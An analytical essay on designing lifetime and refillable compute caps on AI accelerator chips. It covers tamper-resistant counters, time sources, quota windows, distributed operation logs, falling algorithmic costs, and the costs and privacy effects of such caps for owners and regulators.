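In January 2025 German customers discovered that hard drives they had bought as new, some from large retailers such as Amazon, were used. According to Tom's Hardware's *German Seagate customers say their new hard drives were actually used*, most had already run for 15,000 to 36,000 hours, or roughly two to four years. Somebody had reset the drives' SMART data, the standard record of a drive's health and running time.

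The fraudsters had overlooked a second log on Seagate drives, called FARM, which still held the true running hours. gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* (2025) explained how buyers could read it with a free program. A large gap between the two records meant the drive was used.

This worked until the fraudsters learned to alter the second log too. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate hard drive controversy persists* reported that comparing the two totals was no longer reliable, though the hours recorded for each of a drive's read-write heads could still reveal that it was used. Investigators traced the drives to Chinese farms that had mined Chia, a cryptocurrency that uses disk space.

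A second record helps, but both of these were rewritable, so people who had learned to change the first could learn to change the second. An accelerator with a lifetime cap would give its owner a much stronger motive to tamper than a used hard drive did. A one-way tally and a wear sensor would be harder to falsify together, because clearing a fuse and repairing a worn transistor are different problems and software can do neither.

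### Cycles are not seconds

A chip with a monthly quota also has to detect when the month is over. Counting clock cycles, which seems the simplest way, is unreliable because a GPU's clock speed varies. If a designer defined a month as 3.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles, the count would take 30 days at 1,352 MHz, the average in the test by NVIDIA's engineers. An H100 running at its maximum of 1,980 MHz would reach that count in 20 and a half days, so its owner would receive almost 18 monthly quotas a year.

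The designer could instead assume the maximum speed and define a month as 5.1 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The chip's month would then last at least 30 days unless the owner raised the maximum. But a chip averaging 1,352 MHz would wait 44 days for each new quota. The count would also stop whenever the chip was off, so a week of repairs would delay the next quota by a week. These errors would restrict the owner further without weakening the cap, so they may be acceptable in a first version.

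A separate timer that runs at a constant speed would be more accurate. Such timers usually keep time with a quartz crystal on the circuit board, which the owner could replace with a faster one. A crystal that ran 10% fast would shorten a 30-day month to about 27 days. The chip could compare the crystal with its own internal oscillator, but the speed of such oscillators varies with temperature and voltage, so the comparison would catch only large changes.

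### Where could the chip get the date?

**A battery-backed clock** keeps running while the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne say a guarantee processor should have a reliable real-time clock so that it can enforce time-based rules. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, drifting by about a minute a month. But the owner could disconnect the battery, or set the clock forward to get next month's quota early. A sealed enclosure would help, and one that disables the chip when opened probably contains a battery anyway. If the clock stops, the chip should assume that no time has passed while it was off.

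**Signed time** comes from an outside server that the chip trusts. It suits a monthly quota well because the owner has little to gain from interfering. Delaying a message or replaying an old one only sets the chip's date too early, which postpones the next quota. Nobody can obtain April's signed message in March unless the server issues it early or someone steals the server's signing key. One public message a month could therefore serve every chip, and an owner could carry it into an isolated data center on a memory stick. Each chip would have to record which months it had already used, which takes only 60 one-way bits for five years. The spare eFuse bits in existing chips might be enough.

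Signed time works less well for licenses that expire, because an owner could extend a license by replaying an old message with an earlier time. To prevent this, the server would have to sign the time together with a random value sent by the chip, and the chip would need its own timer to track time between replies.

The chip could count **powered-on hours** instead of calendar time, getting a new quota after every 720 hours powered on, however long it has been off in between. Intel's master counter already measures powered-on time. Most accelerators in data centers are on nearly all the time, so the result would be close to a monthly limit. An owner could still accumulate quotas by leaving chips switched on and idle, though not by storing them switched off.

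**Monthly licenses** rely on the issuer to track the date and send April's license in April. The chip needs no clock, only a record of which licenses it has used. The weakness is that an owner can stockpile the licenses for January, February and March and use all three in April. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licenses, regulators require signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier ones. For a monthly cap, the issuer would also have to accept evidence that the chip had canceled a license. Otherwise, an honest owner who had little work in March would get no license in April.

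| Source of time | Works without outside contact? | Includes time while off? | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Yes | Yes | Set the clock forward |
| Signed time | No | Yes | Steal the signing key |
| Powered-on hours | Yes | No | Speed up the timer |
| Monthly licenses | No | Yes | Save up licenses |

If some outside contact is acceptable, signed monthly messages look like the best choice. They need no battery and hardly any memory, and unlike individual licenses, they reveal nothing to the sender about who is using which chips.

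### Twice the quota in 19 days

Even with a perfect clock, the designer has to decide what "per month" means. The simplest rule is a fixed window, in which unused quota doesn't carry over to the next month.

Suppose the monthly quota is 2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 at 25% utilization uses that up in a little over nine days. An owner who leaves the chip idle until about March 22 can use the whole March quota by the end of the month, and then the April quota by about April 10. The chip does 4 × 10²⁰ operations in 19 days, twice what the rule was supposed to allow in a month. With 5,000 chips, the owner could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time.

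The advantage shrinks over longer periods. In a year that begins and ends in late March, the owner can use 13 quotas instead of 12, only 8% more. Fixed windows therefore work reasonably well for limiting training runs that last many months, but poorly for short ones.

Shorter windows would help. With daily quotas of a thirtieth of the monthly amount, a chip could exceed the monthly total by at most about 3% in any 30 days. But at 25% utilization, it would use up its quota in seven and a half hours and then have to wait until the next day. A developer with an urgent two-day job couldn't run it without interruption, even if the chip had been idle for the previous month.

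A rolling window removes the boundary between months. The chip continuously adds up its work over the previous 30 days and stops when the sum reaches the quota. The owner can still use the whole quota in nine days, but the chip then stays stopped for another three weeks, until the first day's work drops out of the sum.

This rule takes more memory because the chip has to store a separate figure for each of the last 30 days and replace the oldest one daily. At 64 bits each, the figures take up 1,920 bits of rewritable memory, which would need protection against an owner restoring old contents. One-way memory would need about 117,000 bits to record a new 64-bit figure every day for five years.

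The third rule is a steadily refilled allowance, which network engineers call a token bucket. The allowance grows at a constant rate r until it reaches a maximum B, and the chip's work reduces it. The chip stores only the current allowance and the time of the last update. If the allowance starts full, the most work the chip can do in a period of length t is B + rt.

This formula shows that refilling doesn't automatically prevent double use. If B is a full monthly quota Q and the allowance refills at Q every 30 days, a chip that starts with a full allowance can do 2Q in 30 days, as it could with fixed windows. Lowering B to a quarter of Q reduces this maximum to 1.25Q. To guarantee no more than Q in any 30 days, the designer could also lower the refill rate to three quarters of Q every 30 days, but then a chip in constant use would get only 75% of its intended quota.

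| Rule | Most work in any 30 days | What the chip has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed monthly window | 2Q | This month's total and which month it is |
| Rolling 30-day window | Q | A total for each of the last 30 days |
| Refilled at Q per 30 days, maximum Q | 2Q | The allowance and the time of the last update |
| Refilled at Q per 30 days, maximum Q/4 | 1.25Q | The allowance and the time of the last update |

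The refilled allowance also disrupts training jobs less because it doesn't have to stop them for weeks. With the quota of 2 × 10²⁰, the allowance grows by about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, while an H100 at 25% utilization uses about 8.9 × 10¹⁷. Once the allowance is empty, the chip can therefore keep running at about 31% of its usual speed.

This rule can work without permanent memory or a calendar if the chip measures only powered-on time and starts with an empty allowance whenever the power comes on. Restarting the chip then never gains the owner anything. With a maximum allowance of Q/4, an owner could lose at most seven and a half days' worth of refilling in a power cut. The chip would still need a timer that the owner couldn't speed up. Its allowance would also keep refilling for as long as it ran, so a regulator who wanted to limit its lifetime total would still need the one-way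 tally.

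## What would a cap limit, and what would it leave alone?

If each of N chips has a lifetime cap of C operations, the fleet can do at most N × C operations. That limit on the total is the only guarantee a per-chip cap provides. The owner of 100,000 H100s, each capped at 10²² operations, could use the fleet's 10²⁷ operations to train one enormous model, to do ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, or to answer chatbot users.

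At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 1.25 × 10²² FP16 operations a year, so it would reach a cap of 10²² operations after about 290 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use up at least 10,000 such chips.

The fleet's total also rises whenever the owner buys more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. At 10²² operations per H100-equivalent, those chips could do 2 × 10²⁸ operations, enough for 200 runs of 10²⁶. If every chip had the same cap regardless of speed, the total would be 8 × 10²⁷, but each TPU would reach its cap 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI also finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If the cap per H100-equivalent stayed the same, the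 number of operations added by new chips would grow at the same rate.

A monthly quota of 10²¹ operations per chip equals 39% of what an H100 could do at its peak rate in 30 days. A job at 40% utilization would reach the quota less than a day before the month ended. The average job in the study by NVIDIA's engineers, at 25% utilization, would never reach it. Ten thousand chips that used their full quota every month could do 10²⁶ operations in ten months. At 25% utilization, the same chips would take almost 16 months, even without a quota.

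The quota would have to be about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations to halve the speed of that average job. Newer chips would reach any fixed quota sooner. A GB200 doing FP16 work at 25% utilization would reach 10²¹ operations in about 18 days.

### Would selling fewer chips do the same job?

A chip's lifetime operations are already limited to its peak rate multiplied by its service life. An H100 could do about 1.6 × 10²³ FP16 operations in five years at its peak rate, or 6.2 × 10²² at 40% utilization. A lifetime cap above 6.2 × 10²² would rarely matter. A cap of 10²² would cut a busy chip's total to about a sixth, and a government could get the same total across all chips by allowing the sale of a sixth as many uncapped ones.

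The two policies differ in how fast the owner can work. The table assumes 40% utilization and a service life of five years.

| Fleet | Most operations in five years | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, no cap | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| 10,000 H100s, capped at 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| 1,600 H100s, no cap | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 years |
| 62,000 H100s, capped at 10²² | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 47 days |

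The second and third fleets have the same total, but the capped one can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations more than six times sooner. Limiting the number of chips is the better tool if the concern is that somebody will train a dangerous model before anyone can react, and it needs no new hardware. A lifetime cap does not limit speed, which suits owners who need a lot of computing for a short time, such as a university with a deadline.

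The stronger argument for a cap is that it keeps working after the sale. A government that regrets selling 10,000 ordinary chips can do little about how they are used over the next five years. If the chips are capped, it knows the most computation they will ever do, and if the cap is refillable, it can stop issuing the licenses that refill it. But a cap can't replace a count of chips, because the government needs both the number of chips (N) and the cap on each (C) to calculate the total limit, N × C.

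### Exports, leases and treaties

A lifetime cap probably suits export control better than any other use, because the seller wants to limit the buyer's total computation and may never get to inspect the chips. Smuggling shows why the size of the cap matters. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. If they cost $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. With a lifetime cap of 10²² operations each, they could still do 10²⁷ in total, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model.

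A refillable cap would limit the smuggled fleet much more tightly. If each chip left the factory with an allowance of 10²⁰ operations, about five days of training at 25% utilization, the fleet could do 10²⁵ operations before it stopped. Because the fleet is so large, that is still enough for a training run at the EU's threshold.

When a chip is leased, its owner and its user are different companies. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its data center capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A cumulative counter on one of those chips would add every tenant's work to one total. The owner could read the counter at the start and end of each lease, as a car rental company reads an odometer, and report the difference. A regulator would then need the rental records as well as the chips, and would have to add up each tenant's use across every company it rents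 from.

A lifetime cap would also change lease pricing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At 40% utilization, a chip capped at 10²² operations would last about 7,000 hours and earn $10,500 to $21,000 in total. A tenant who ran it at 10% utilization would pay the same hourly rent but use a quarter as many of the capped operations each hour, so owners would probably charge by the operation instead.

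A treaty may need to stop training quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to pause dangerous training, but a lifetime cap would act far too slowly for that. On the day of the pause, a fleet of 10,000 chips that had each used half of a 10²²-operation cap could still perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip instead held a single license for 10²⁰ operations, the fleet could perform at most 10²⁴ more.

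A treaty might also need to limit speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals that set thresholds of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster's capacity and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. About 100,000 H100s would reach the first threshold at peak performance. At 25% utilization, that cluster would reach the second in under five days, and a lifetime cap of 10²² operations on each chip would not slow it down.

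*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on the computation used both to train and to run AI models, through laws and security features in chips, to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. A cap that counts all arithmetic is better suited to limiting both uses than to limiting training alone. But a system with plenty of allowance left can still run at full speed, so keeping AI from operating too quickly would require a limit on the rate of computation.

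### What a total leaves out

The counter counts every operation the same way, whether the operation helps train a model or answer a user's question. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of its data center for serving users and 20% for training, but is using all of it for one large training run. If the chips' counters add up to 10²⁶ operations, the claim implies 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training, a fifth of the actual amount. The total is consistent with both the claimed use and the actual use.

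This problem is larger because much computing goes into running models rather than training them. Epoch AI cites press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, with the last figure spread over several years. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI-optimized cloud infrastructure in 2026 to be about $23 billion for inference and $19 billion for training, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. That would be the first year organizations spent more on running models than on training them. If operations divide in the same way as spending, which is uncertain, more than half of the operations a cap restricted would be ordinary use.

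Even the training share goes mostly to work other than training released models. Denain and Wu calculated that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that were never released and other research. The margins of error are wide, and one video model with an uncertain training cost accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total.

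At 9.6% of about $5 billion, OpenAI's final runs cost roughly $480 million. That is about 7% of all its spending on computing in 2024, which also included $1.8 billion for inference. If operations were proportional to spending, a company whose chips had done 10²⁷ operations would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ of them on final runs, probably divided among several models. The same 10²⁷ operations could also come from a single run about fourteen times as large as those final runs combined.

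Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do, as Denain and Wu point out. If utilization were twice as high in final runs as in everything else, final runs would account for about 13% of operations.

Training and inference are also getting harder to tell apart. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores, because much of the work is generating text. On the chip, this looks a lot like generating text for users. A regulator who tried to exempt inference from the cap, perhaps by recognizing its pattern of memory traffic, might exempt a lot of training too.

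Counting all of a fleet's computing has an advantage over the single-model thresholds in current laws because the total includes experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final runs took less computing than those of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a threshold for final runs would rank the newer model lower. Including experiments, the total for GPT-5 was probably higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

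The total counted against the cap would also include a lot of wasted computation. If a run crashes and repeats its last thousand steps, those steps use up allowance twice, and a model that its developer throws away still uses up allowance. This gives developers a useful incentive to avoid waste, but the regulator can't infer from a large total that the owner has built anything capable.

A developer with a low operation count may still have a capable model, because it can benefit from computing done elsewhere. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's models, a practice called distillation. Counters on MiniMax's chips would record the operations used to train on those exchanges, but not the much larger number Anthropic used to train Claude.

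### A log that travels with the data

To limit one model rather than one chip, the count has to follow the model across all the chips that work on it. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this with their interlock, the component through which all of an accelerator's data passes. It works as follows:

1. Each chip restarts with its memory cleared. Its interlock picks a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
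2. As the chip works, the interlock adds to the count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, a list of every session that could have contributed to the data and how many operations each had done.
4. The receiving interlock merges that log with its own. It adds any sessions it hasn't seen, and where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

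Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A receives separate entries of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. It already has the first, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000.

Each entry takes 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips takes about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically send one another, but the load depends on how often chips send the log. The standard network link for an H100 carries 50 GB per second in each direction, so sending one log takes about 0.6 milliseconds, but attaching a full log to a thousand messages a second would use 60% of the link. Petrie and Aarne suggest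 that chips in the middle of the network could summarize groups of entries, which would reduce the load.

The log puts an upper bound on the work behind a result, because it includes all the work that could have influenced that result. If a chip served users for a week and then joined a training run without restarting, the log would include that week's work. The log can also miss some work. A chip that generates failed attempts at a reasoning problem and never sends anything adds nothing to the log, even though discarding the failures helped select the good examples.

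The bigger loophole is data from outside the cluster. A developer could stop a run, save the half-trained model, and bring it back later as if it were ordinary data with no history. To counter this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, perhaps by checking random samples, and confirm that humans produced it. The interlock would record a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data is altered, and compare it with the hash the auditor approved. The inspection might also catch text copied from another company's model, if the auditor recognized it.

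The other countermeasure is to delay incoming data. The system could halt any workload at 10²⁶ operations and refuse outside data until it was three months old. To reach 10²⁷ operations, a developer would have to run ten workloads in sequence, which Petrie and Aarne say would take at least 30 months. (The nine delays between ten workloads alone add up to 27 months.) Even a delay of a few seconds might be enough to obstruct a developer who wanted to run the workloads in parallel, because chips training one model constantly exchange results.

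This design limits the total compute used in a run, which is what most advocates of caps want to limit. Spreading a run over more chips doesn't avoid the limit, since the entries still add up to the same total. However, the design requires an interlock and a sealed enclosure around every participating accelerator, and neither exists for data-center chips. A lifetime cap needs only a counter, some one-way memory and a switch.

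### How fast does a fixed limit loosen?

A cap limits operations, but people care about what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from each operation. There is a lot of recent evidence on how fast AI costs are falling, but most of it measures prices, which also fall for reasons that don't affect a cap.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for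 a new capability until competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, and found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at models with downloadable weights, since competition should keep those prices close to cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

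*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. The quality adjustment is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moves the result by 0.49 log points a year, even though it hardly changes the ranking of models.

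The last column of the table shows what each rate would amount to if it held for three years.

| Source and measure | Annual fall | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | 2,200-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 125- to 1,000-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, share due to algorithms | 3-fold | 27-fold |
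| Zhu, quality-adjusted price | 2.1-fold | 9-fold |
| Zhu, price per completed task | none | none |

The threefold estimate is the most relevant to a cap on operations, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins lower prices without changing how many operations a task takes. Even three may be somewhat too high. What remains after dividing out hardware prices could include other savings, such as serving models in shorter number formats, and a cap would still count those operations in full. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate varied widely, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest, though these figures include the effects of hardware and competition.

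If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a chip with 10²² operations left could do as much three years from now as it could do today with 2.7 × 10²³. This gives owners a reason to save their operations. A developer that bought capped chips now and left them idle would have a much more valuable stock of operations later, so a lifetime cap meant to delay dangerous training could reward developers who wait. Licenses that expire would remove this incentive.

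All these studies measure the cost of running models. Training efficiency may improve at a different rate, and that rate may differ between large and small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help larger runs more. In a hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many innovations are like this, a cap strict enough to keep runs small would lose its effect more slowly than one that allowed large runs.

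Zhu's last result implies that a company using the newest reasoning models may need as many operations per task as it did last year, or more. So a fixed cap can become looser for someone trying to reproduce an old capability while staying just as tight for companies doing up-to-date work, which the cap isn't aimed at.

The obvious response is to lower the cap over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could revise the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance, as measured by a broad set of tests, with fewer operations than before. They would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise. This works for a refillable cap, but to keep up with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, an issuer would have to cut each year's allowances to a third of the previous year's. Users whose tasks needed as many operations as before would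 have no efficiency gain to offset the cut.

### Who would bear the cost?

A lifetime cap restricts steady users of chips the most. An H100 running constantly at 40% utilization reaches 10²² operations in 290 days, while one running a tenth of the time at the same utilization takes eight years. Someone running a translation service would therefore hit the limit long before a developer that kept its chips for occasional large experiments, although those experiments are closer to what the cap is meant to limit.

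Over five years, the steady user would need seven chips to do the work of one. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate how much extra cost developers would tolerate for their own hardware: 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong high-level support. Buying seven chips instead of one far exceeds even the highest figure. To keep the extra purchases to 5%, the cap would have to be about 5.9 × 10²² operations, so close to what the chip would do anyway that it would hardly limit anyone.

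Aguirre argues that companies could still innovate and profit under caps, with clear limits only on the most dangerous systems. That could be true of a limit on each model's compute, which most users would never approach, but not of a strict limit on each chip, which would affect a hospital's chip and a frontier developer's alike.

Scientists who emulate high-precision arithmetic would use up their allowance even sooner. With a refillable cap and generous allowances, most other users would have to do little more than renew their licenses, provided the renewals arrived on time.

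A cap would also make a used chip's price depend on how many operations it had left. An H100 that has used 9 × 10²¹ of its 10²² operations, for example, has 29 days of work left at 40% utilization. This would hurt anyone who relies on cheap secondhand chips. It would also take away some of the first owner's investment, because a chip that can no longer compute is worth little more than its materials. Regulators would benefit because they wouldn't have to track worn-out chips that can't be revived. Honest buyers would benefit too, because a total that sellers couldn't reset would show how much a chip had been used.

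### What license renewals reveal

A fixed lifetime cap sends no information to anyone, but with a refillable cap, the issuer learns from each renewal that a chip has used up its previous allowance or is about to. Suppose each license is for 10²⁰ operations and a company has 5,000 H100s. At 25% utilization, it needs about 1,070 licenses a day. If that rises to 1,710, the issuer can infer that utilization has risen to 40%, perhaps because a large training run has begun. The issuer doesn't learn what the model is, but the timing alone would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government.

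Petrie's licenses for clock cycles reveal less, because an idle chip uses up cycles too. The renewals show mainly that the chips are switched on, which is better for privacy but makes cycles a poor measure of training.

Larger licenses would also reveal much less of the pattern of use, but they weaken the issuer's control. At 25% utilization, a chip uses up 10²⁰ operations in under five days and 10²¹ in 47. With the larger license, a refusal could therefore take up to 47 days to take effect, or longer if the chip is less busy. A company could instead hide its actual use by requesting the same number of licenses every month, but spare licenses would pile up unless they expired.

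A certificate for a finished model that includes the full distributed log would reveal how many chips worked on the model and how much each one did, which is about the most a competitor could learn from a meter. The log can be reduced to a single total before anyone outside the company sees it, but the details are needed to combine several pieces of work without double-counting. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping more general records on site, like an aircraft's black box, and opening them only after an incident, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the information is less sensitive.

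Under a refillable cap, a government could refuse licenses to a foreign company for reasons unrelated to safety, even if it couldn't see how the company used its chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that changes to the rules on their hardware should need approval from several parties, for example a supermajority for major updates and fewer signatures for small adjustments within an agreed range. The same arrangement could cover licenses. This would make it harder for one government to cut off its rivals, but also harder to stop anyone quickly, since a pause might need the consent of a country whose own companies wanted to keep training.
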